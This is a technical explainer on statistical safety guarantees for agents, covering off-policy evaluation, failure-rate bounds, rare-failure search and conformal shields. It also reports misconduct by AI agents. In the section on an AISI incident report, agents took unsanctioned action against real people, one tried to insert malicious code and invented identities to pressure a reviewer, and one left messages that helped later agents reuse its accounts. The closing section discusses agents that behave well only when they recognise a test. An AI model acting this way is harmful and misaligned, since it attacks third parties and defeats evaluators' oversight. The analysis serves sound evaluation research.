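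For long tasks, the theorem still has an advantage over importance sampling. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that importance sampling methods need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon. If the range of values is fixed, SPIBB's tolerance grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). However, the theorem assumes a finite MDP, while importance sampling needs no model.

SPIBB also has a neural network version, tested on a simulated helicopter, which counts data from similar states as partial evidence about a given state. Trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, a standard deep learning algorithm produced a policy much worse than the old one. The SPIBB version produced a policy with a better average result than the old one and, with a threshold of at least 8, a better average over the worst 10 per cent of runs. No theorem covers this version, because similar states may behave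 differently.

### Pessimism and coverage

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB treats a count of 19 quite differently from a count of 20. Pessimistic offline learning replaces the threshold with a gradual penalty for uncertainty. It subtracts this penalty from each estimated value, whereas an optimistic algorithm would add a bonus, and then picks the policy with the highest penalized value.

For example, suppose 8,000 of 10,000 parcels arrived on time through the long corridor and 9 of 10 through the short one. The estimates are 0.80 and 0.90, so an algorithm that ignores uncertainty picks the short corridor. With δ = 0.01 divided between the two, Hoeffding's inequality gives lower limits of 0.78 and 0.38, so the pessimistic algorithm picks the long one. If 900 of 1,000 parcels had arrived on time through the short corridor, its lower limit would be 0.85 and the pessimistic algorithm would pick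 it too.

Let L(π) be the lower limit for policy π, and suppose all the limits are correct. If the algorithm picks the policy π̂ with the highest limit, then for every other policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π).

The loss relative to π is therefore at most V(π) − L(π), the uncertainty about π's value. The data must cover one good policy well but can cover all the bad ones poorly.

The concentrability coefficient C measures this coverage. It is usually defined as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the target policy would visit a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. If a good policy uses the short corridor on every delivery but only 1 per cent of the recorded trips did, C is 100. Steier describes a general pattern in which the data needed is a product of several factors, one of which grows with C.

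C can be far smaller than the weights in importance sampling. With the coin-tossing policy, suppose the robot passes through the same 20 positions whatever it does. Each right action then occurs in half the records, so C is 2, although the weight of a matching trip is about a million. A method that uses the Markov property can combine the first step of one trip with the second step of another. If one wrong action ends the trip instead, the last right action occurs in only about one record in a million, and C is also about a million.

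When C is infinite, the target policy visits a pair that never appears in the data. Steier notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

### Actions that the records do not contain

If the old policy never entered the short corridor, the robot's records contain no data about it, just as a robot facing two untried doors has no data about either. However many records there are, no valid lower bound on the value of trips through that corridor can be above 0.

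Importance sampling respects this limit. Thomas and colleagues prove in the appendix to *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that their lower bound remains correct when actions are missing, because the calculation treats every trip with an unrecorded action as if it had earned the minimum reward. If the new policy uses the short corridor for half its deliveries and the long corridor is worth 0.8, the estimate can only approach 0.4. The owner therefore keeps the old policy, even if the short corridor is perfect. SPIBB has the same result because it gives an untried action the old policy's probability, which is zero.

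This problem is common because many working systems always take the same action in the same state. Their records contain no information about other actions unless somebody has made the system vary its choices.

Further assumptions can fill the gap. If stopping distance changes smoothly with speed, tests at one speed put bounds on the stopping distance at another. A simulator can supply the missing trips. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) resamples the data and uses models learned from them to obtain approximate lower bounds, and *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to compute confidence intervals from both real and synthetic data. But if no record shows what happens in the short corridor, the estimate for that corridor comes entirely from the model, and resampling the records cannot reveal that the model is wrong there.

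### Causes that nobody recorded

Records can also mislead even when they contain every action many times. Suppose a person used to choose the corridor and could see whether the short one was crowded, but the robot's log did not include this. The short corridor is clear half the time. When it is clear, 95 per cent of parcels sent through it arrive on time, compared with 45 per cent when it is crowded. The person chose it on 90 per cent of the clear occasions and 10 per cent of the crowded ones.

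In the log, the short corridor has a success rate of

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

A robot that cannot see the crowd succeeds only 70 per cent of the time if it always takes the shorter route, compared with 80 per cent in the long corridor. More data shrink the confidence interval around 0.90 instead of the true rate of 0.70, which makes the error worse in one respect. Importance sampling, SPIBB and pessimistic learning all fail in the same way if they use this log.

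Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, propose a method for this situation. One version uses a mediator, which is a recorded quantity through which the action has its whole effect. For a car, the action could be how hard the driver presses the pedal, the mediator m the brake pressure, and the hidden variable how slippery the road is. If x is the recorded state and u the action, the probability of the next state x′ when a controller chooses u is

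Σ_m P(m | x, u) × Σ_u′ P(u′ | x) P(x′ | x, u′, m).

The first factor describes how the pedal changes the brake pressure. The inner sum describes how the pressure changes the car's motion, averaged over the actions drivers took in that state. This average removes the link between a driver's choice and the condition of the road. All the terms come from the records.

The formula is correct only if the hidden variable does not affect the mediator directly. An anti-lock system that lowers brake pressure on ice would violate this. The records must also contain different pressures for the same pedal position. Given the recorded state, the hidden variable must be independent of everything that happened earlier. A road that stays icy for a whole journey violates this condition unless the recorded state reveals the ice.

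The controller uses the corrected statistics to estimate the probability of staying safe until the end of the episode. At each step it allows only actions at least as safe as a reference policy's average, so the expected probability of staying safe never falls. At least one action always qualifies, because the safest action cannot be below that average.

Jing and Nakahira tested their controller on a simulated drive of ten steps, with a target of an 80 per cent chance of obeying the speed limits. In the log, human drivers braked harder on slippery roads, but the log did not record how slippery the roads were. Over 100 simulations of 100 trips each, the new controller met the target, while a controller that used the uncorrected log did not. However, Jing and Nakahira gave their controller an unbiased estimate of the safety probabilities instead of making it learn them from the log, so the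 experiment tested the control rule but not the correction for the missing data. Their proof also gives no confidence level for a finite number of records.

### Checks before deployment

An owner can check several of these assumptions from the records or from the way the old system worked.

| Assumption | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The logged action probabilities are correct | See whether the importance weights average about 1 | Rare, very large weights |
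| The data cover the new policy | Count visits to each pair and look for extreme weights | States that only the new policy would reach |
| The test data did not influence the choice of policy | Review how the data were split and how many tests took place | Unreported earlier tests |
| The environment does not change | Compare early and late records | Changes after deployment |
| The model or value function fits | Measure its errors on held-out records | Errors where there are no data |
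| No unrecorded cause influenced the actions | Examine the inputs to the old policy | Anything a human operator noticed but did not log |

The first check works because the expected average weight under the old policy is exactly 1 if that policy has some chance of taking each action the new policy would take. In the example with 1,000 deliveries, 100 weights of 9 and 900 weights of 1/9 add up to 1,000, so they average 1. If the new policy would take actions that the old policy never takes on a third of its trips, the expected average drops to two-thirds. In the coin-tossing example, the average weight would usually be zero.

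Steier recommends a coverage test as a condition for deployment. If coverage is poor, the owner should collect more data and report an interval for the new policy instead of switching to it. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees become approximate if the environment is not stationary. They mention that advertisers often retrain their policies every day for this reason.

The records alone cannot rule out that something unrecorded influenced the choice of actions. If a program chose every action using only logged inputs and a random number generator, its owner can confirm from the code that nothing else affected the choices. A hospital usually cannot confirm this, because doctors also respond to things they see but do not record.

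## Testing a trained agent: trials, rare failures and new environments

An owner who can run the new policy can keep it unchanged, send the robot on n trips and count the failures, instead of estimating the policy's value from the old policy's records. If the trips are independent and each fails with the same probability p, the count follows a binomial distribution. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson showed how to calculate an exact confidence limit on p from such a count.

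### An exact limit on the failure rate

Suppose the robot fails k times in n trials. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p that solves

P(at most k failures in n trials) = δ.

For any failure rate p above the limit, the probability of a result at least as good as this one is below δ. The probability that the limit is below the true failure rate is therefore at most δ, for any failure rate and any number of trials.

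With no failures the equation is (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

For δ = 0.05 this is about 3/n. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives upper limits on the failure rate of 13.9 per cent after 20 failure-free robot trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion program runs for one in a billion. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion trials for the one-in-a-million limit, because it ignores the small variance of rare events.

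An agent that completes n test trips without a failure could therefore still fail about three times in the next n trips. If a company's robot makes 10,000 test deliveries without an accident and then makes 10,000 deliveries a day, the test has not ruled out three accidents a day.

The robot's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is exactly one in a million, the robot gets through three million trials without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. At one in ten million it passes 74 per cent of the time, and at one in 100 million 97 per cent. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million trials for the same limit, and one that allows three needs 7.8 million.

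The calculation doesn't depend on how the policy works. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed program, such as controllers for the antennas of a telephone network. The buyer can send observations and see the resulting actions, but cannot inspect the policy's network or its training. The paper counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, because counting only safety violations would favour an agent that ends every episode immediately.

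GS and colleagues advise against the textbook interval based on the normal distribution because it is unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. After 20 trials without a failure, for example, it gives a failure rate of 0 plus or minus 0. They also repeat the test at many levels of sensor and actuator noise to map the conditions in which the policy is reliable enough. Certifying a failure rate of at most 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence takes 45 failure-free episodes at one noise level. If the buyer tests 100 levels and wants 90 per cent confidence that all the certificates are correct, the union bound raises this to 135 per level.

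Independence is easy to arrange in a simulator, which can draw a fresh starting state and fresh noise for every episode. It is harder with a physical robot because, as *Physical AI* points out, trials may share a setup or an operator. Suppose a robot makes 100 trips a day for ten days, and falls on every trip if the cleaners have waxed the floor that morning. A thousand trips without a fall then count as only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

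### Looking at the results more than once

The exact limit assumes that the evaluator chose n in advance, but many evaluators look at the results as they come in and stop when they are good enough.

Suppose the robot's true failure rate is 5 per cent, and the evaluator wants to certify that it is lower. At δ = 0.05, the evaluator can use a test that allows no failures in 59 trials, one in 93, two in 124 or three in 153. An evaluator who picks one of these tests beforehand wrongly passes the robot at most 5 per cent of the time. If the evaluator instead starts with 59 trials and extends the test to the next length whenever the robot does not pass, the chance of wrongly passing it is 4.9 per cent after 59 trials, 7.5 per cent by 93, 9.3 per cent by 124 and 10.6 per cent by 153. If the evaluator can keep extending the test without limit, the robot is certain to pass eventually.

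A sequential bound holds after every trial simultaneously, so the evaluator can check the results at any time. One way to build such a bound is with a running score that starts at 1. To test whether the failure rate is at least p₀, the evaluator picks a lower rate p₁ and multiplies the score by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) after each clean trial and by p₁/p₀ after each failure. If the true rate is p₀ or higher, the score does not rise on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore stop when the score reaches 20 and certify with 95 per cent confidence that the robot's failure rate is below p₀.

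If p₀ is one in a million and p₁ is a tenth of that, the score reaches 20 after about 3.3 million trials without a failure, compared with three million for the fixed test. Each failure divides the score by ten, which requires another 2.6 million clean trials to make up but does not end the test. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* likewise finds that bounds valid at any time increase the number of runs by only a small factor.

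Stopping early can also save trials. *Physical AI* reports on a sequential test that compares two robot policies in 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials at the same error rates.

### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures that look well suited to a binomial interval. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven AI models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

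Ten out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, and the exact 95 per cent interval, which allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, runs from 4.0 to 14.6 per cent. The interval does not describe any one model, because AISI's figures imply that nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Exact 95 per cent interval |
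|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10 to 36 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1 to 15 per cent |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 to 8 per cent |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 4 to 15 per cent |

The pooled rate depends on how many runs used each model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and the model had behaved as it did in its actual 43, the rate would have been about 21 per cent.

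Even the interval for Mythos 5 is doubtful, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions it catalogued to a single sustained line of activity. Nine runs that influence each other give less information than nine independent decisions to break the rules, so the uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

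The tasks were also far from a random sample of what people ask agents to do. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task's scope to solve it. This evaluation became public because something went wrong in it, so its rate probably overstates the rate across all of AISI's tests. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The figures do rule out a rate near zero for Mythos 5 under these conditions, which matters because the behaviour is serious.

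### Success horizons and small failure limits

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reports a different kind of reliability, based on how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

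Certifying such success rates for a fixed kind of task takes few trials. Five trials without a failure are enough to show a success rate above 50 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and 14 are enough for 80 per cent.

Much higher reliability may only be possible on much shorter tasks. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate as it works, and has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. It would then complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 5 hours and 99 per cent of those that take 14 minutes. Its failure rate would be as low as one in a million only on tasks that take a person less than a tenth of a second. Real models need not follow this rule, and may recover from many of their mistakes. But a long 50 per cent horizon is almost no evidence about one-in-a-million failures, since no realistic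 number of test tasks could reveal them.

Failing a task is also different from doing harm. A model may be safe even if it gives up on half its tasks, and a model that completes nearly all of them may occasionally do so by attacking somebody's computer.

### When harm takes several steps

Developers often worry about outcomes that an agent can reach only through a series of stages, such as setting up its own servers and then acquiring money. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and check whether it reaches that milestone.

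*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a record without any successes proves about an agent that can try many times. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the agent must pass four milestones and has a 0.1 probability of passing each one per attempt. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about 1 per cent. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs four successes in total, and its chance is 99 per cent.

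The same test results therefore support different claims depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. With ten failed test attempts at each of four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can certify, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that the agent's chance of finishing is at most 1 per cent. This bound holds over at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but over only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

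The proof counts the possible windows in which the agent could complete each stretch without a failure, then applies the union bound. The agent may learn and adapt, provided that after any history its chance of passing the next milestone does not exceed its chance in the test. The test does not check this condition, and limiting the average chance is not enough. Suppose that in 1 per cent of its campaigns an agent finds a method that always works, and in the rest it always fails. Tests from a fresh start would show a 1 per cent success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, but the agent passes both in 1 campaign out of 100.

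### Searching for failures in a simulator

Most owners cannot run three million physical trips, so the robot may have to practise in a simulator. Even there, random testing can take longer than training did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent used in training, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall.

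"Rigorous Agent Evaluation: An Adversarial Approach to Uncover Catastrophic Failures" proposes testing the agent where it is most likely to fail. A neural network predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of a race track or the position of a simulated humanoid's joints. The final agent fails too rarely to train this network, so the network learns from failures earlier in the same agent's training. The evaluator then samples many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

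The search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall on the humanoid, while random testing took 3,100 times as many. On a simulated racing car, the search took five episodes and random testing took 1,000. Finding a fall on the humanoid took 6 minutes, compared with about 77 hours for random testing. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, the search was still 61 times faster.

Finding a failure does not reveal how common failures are. For that, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which here reweights starting conditions where off-policy evaluation reweights recorded actions. If condition x occurs with probability p(x) and the evaluator tests it with probability q(x), a failure there counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. If f(x) is the chance of failing from x, the variance of the estimate depends on

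Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x),

which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x).

Suppose one floor in 1,000 is wet. The robot falls on 1 per cent of trips across wet floors and on one in 100 million trips across dry floors, so its overall failure rate is about one in 100,000. The formula assigns half of the tests to wet floors, where each fall counts as 1/500 of a fall. The evaluator needs about 1/250 as many trips as with random testing to reach the same accuracy.

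The savings were smaller in the experiments. Random testing took 11,000 episodes on the car and 510,000 on the humanoid to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability. Importance sampling took 750 episodes on the car, 14 times fewer, and 15,000 on the humanoid, 34 times fewer.

Both uses depend on the predictor. Uesato and colleagues assume that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the predictor assigns a near-zero risk to a dangerous condition, the evaluator almost never tests it. As in off-policy evaluation, the estimate then depends on rare cases with enormous weights, so nearly every individual estimate is too low. A Clopper–Pearson limit from random tests avoids this problem because it doesn't use the predictor. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both methods side by side, which at worst doubles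 the amount of testing.

Proving a program correct on most of its inputs can also reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* does this by combining testing with symbolic reasoning. If the proof covers all but one input in 1,000, the failure rate on the remaining inputs only has to be one in a million for the overall rate to be one in a billion. Testing then takes three million clean runs on those inputs instead of three billion on all inputs. Large neural networks are usually too complex for such proofs.

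With language models, the output is random as well as the input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given question. It samples answers from a deliberately unsafe model and reweights them. The main difficulty is building an unsafe model that produces the same harmful answers as the original. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that twelve models would consume extreme amounts of resources. The estimates vary substantially between models and prompt distributions, so an estimate from one set of prompts may not hold for another.

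### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

When nobody knows where to look for failures, testers can extrapolate instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts a language model's behaviour over many queries from its behaviour over a few.

Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. Testers can measure this probability even when it is far too small for a harmful answer to appear in the test. The forecast is based on how fast the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

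Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 per cent have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the worst query has a probability of one in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so going from the worst of 100 queries to the worst of 1,000 multiplies the logarithm by about two-thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

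When the transformed probabilities have a Gumbel-type tail, this pattern follows from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues plot the ten highest values of −ln(−ln p) from the test against the logarithm of the number of queries, fit a straight line to them, and extend it.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, while the simpler method's were too low 72 per cent of the time. If these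 figures cover the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Forecasts were more accurate for some other quantities. The forecast chance that at least one of many queries would produce the harmful answer was off by 1.3 orders of magnitude when the test had 1,000 queries. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from a model, forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct three times out of four.

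A developer can use such forecasts as an early warning, but they are not PAC guarantees. They have no failure probability δ, because nothing ensures that the line stays straight beyond the test data. Ten points determine the line, so an unlucky test set can shift it considerably. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by six.

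### Policies trained on sampled environments

The bounds so far apply to a policy that was fixed before the test. A developer with only 1,000 building plans may not want to keep half of them for testing. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, let the developer use the same plans to train the policy and to compute the guarantee.

The developer starts with a probability distribution P₀ over policies, chosen before seeing any of the plans. Training turns it into another distribution P, and in each new building the robot draws its policy at random from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training buildings, whatever P the training produces,

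true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution from P₀. If P₀ is uniform over 22,000 policies and training selects one of them, the KL divergence is ln 22,000, or about 10. The bound is then similar to a union bound over all 22,000 policies.

The proof has three steps:

1. For a single policy, let g be the difference between its true and its training failure rate. Over random draws of the training buildings, exp(2Ng²) has a mean of at most 2√N.
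2. This remains true after averaging over P₀, which does not depend on the buildings. By Markov's inequality, the average of exp(2Ng²) over P₀ is at most 2√N/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The mean of any quantity under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the mean of its exponential under P₀. Applying this to 2Ng² and taking the square root gives the bound.

For example, suppose the robot fails in 5 per cent of 1,000 training buildings, KL is 10 and δ is 0.01. The second term is then 9.7 per cent, so the failure rate in new buildings is at most 14.7 per cent. A sharper version of the bound, which accounts for the small variance of rare failures, lowers this limit to 10.4 per cent.

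An ordinary test could give a tighter bound here. If the developer trained on 500 buildings and the policy failed in 25 of the other 500, the exact upper limit on its failure rate would be about 8 per cent. PAC-Bayes is worth using when holding back half of the buildings would make the policy noticeably worse, or when training changes P₀ very little. A large neural network can easily produce a KL divergence of 2,000, which makes the bound vacuous for 1,000 buildings.

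The guarantee covers new buildings only if they come from the same distribution as the training buildings, so training on a thousand office plans gives no bound for a hospital.

### Safety limits while the agent runs

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a margin for the next prediction. This margin can help the robot decide how close it may come to the stairs at a given moment, which a limit on the average failure rate does not.

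Suppose the robot predicts its next position at every step and has recorded 99 prediction errors. If the next error is exchangeable with these, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely, it is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. With probability at least 95 per cent, it is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. If that recorded error is 12 centimetres, the robot can treat any action as unsafe when its predicted position lies within 12 centimetres of the edge. In general, with t recorded errors, the margin that covers the next error with probability at least 1 − δ is the recorded error at rank (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

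The rule needs no model of the errors, but it needs many recorded errors when δ is small. For δ of one in a million, the robot needs at least 999,999, since with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of errors and the margin is infinite. The 95 per cent is also an average over all situations, so the margin may hold almost always on carpet but only half the time on wet tiles.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction in a shield, a program that checks a policy's actions before the robot carries them out. Friction, mass or some other unobserved quantity may differ between episodes, so the system estimates the current dynamics from the latest transitions. It does this by adjusting the weights of a few pretrained functions, without retraining the policy. The shield samples several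 actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, adds the conformal margin and removes the actions that are too risky.

Kwon and colleagues report that their method balances reward and safety better than earlier methods on standard simulated robot tasks, including with dynamics that did not occur in training. Their theory connects the size of the prediction errors to the average cost per step over an infinitely long run. Such an average is useful for scrapes and near misses, but is of little use for an accident that ends the run.

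Steps within a run are not exchangeable either, because a robot that has reached a wet floor is likely to still be on it at the next step. Adaptive conformal prediction therefore widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Over a long run, the share of misses then approaches δ even if conditions keep changing. But the margin widens only after a miss, so the robot may fall on the stairs before the margin adjusts.

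### When conditions change after the test

Suppose the robot has completed three million trips without a failure, and the company then starts sending one trip in 1,000 through a loading bay that was not in the test. The test results put no limit on the failure rate in the loading bay, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000.

If the same situations only become more or less common, the limit rises less. If no situation becomes more than 20 times as frequent as in the test, the failure rate can rise by a factor of at most 20. CVaR at 5 per cent allows the same reweighting. An owner can sometimes justify such a factor for the weather or the number of visitors, but hardly for people trying to make the system fail. Jones and colleagues did not study changes of this kind, but they note that such people may adapt their queries to the model.

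Noise tests like those of GS and colleagues extend a guarantee only to the types of disturbance the evaluator thought of. The guarantee does not cover the loading bay unless the evaluator included it in the tests.

### Tuning on the test

Choosing a policy by its test results can invalidate the test, even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 5 per cent, and tests each on 59 trips. Each version has a 4.9 per cent chance of completing all its trips without a failure, but the chance that at least one version does so is 99 per cent. If the developer releases that version and reports its 59 clean trips, the certificate is false. The union bound corrects for this by raising the requirement from 59 to 149 clean trips per version.

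No such correction is available when the developer studies each failure, repairs the policy and runs the same test again, because the test has then become part of the training. Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for failures by replaying situations in which an agent had failed during training. One of their humanoids would have passed a test made only of those situations, but it still fell from other starting positions. After each repair, the developer needs new trials drawn from the same distribution but not yet used for any decision.

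### Agents that recognise a test

A robot in a corridor behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may detect signs of a test and behave differently because of them. Trials then measure the model's failure rate when those signs are present, which can differ from its rate in use even if the tasks are identical.

The 2026 incidents show how hard it can be to tell what an agent believed. Anthropic found four incidents in which its model Claude was working on the open internet because of a misconfiguration, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. An agent that believes its targets are imaginary may do things it would not do to real people, so such a test could overstate the danger. AISI says its evidence is mixed on whether the agent in its most serious case knew its actions were real.

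The opposite error matters more for a safety certificate. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence of how it will behave in use. If it fails to recognise 1 per cent of tests, three million clean trials count as only 30,000, and the upper limit on its failure rate in use is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The evaluator can calculate this limit only by knowing what percentage of tests the agent fails to recognise. An agent that recognises every test could pass any number of them and still fail on every real task.
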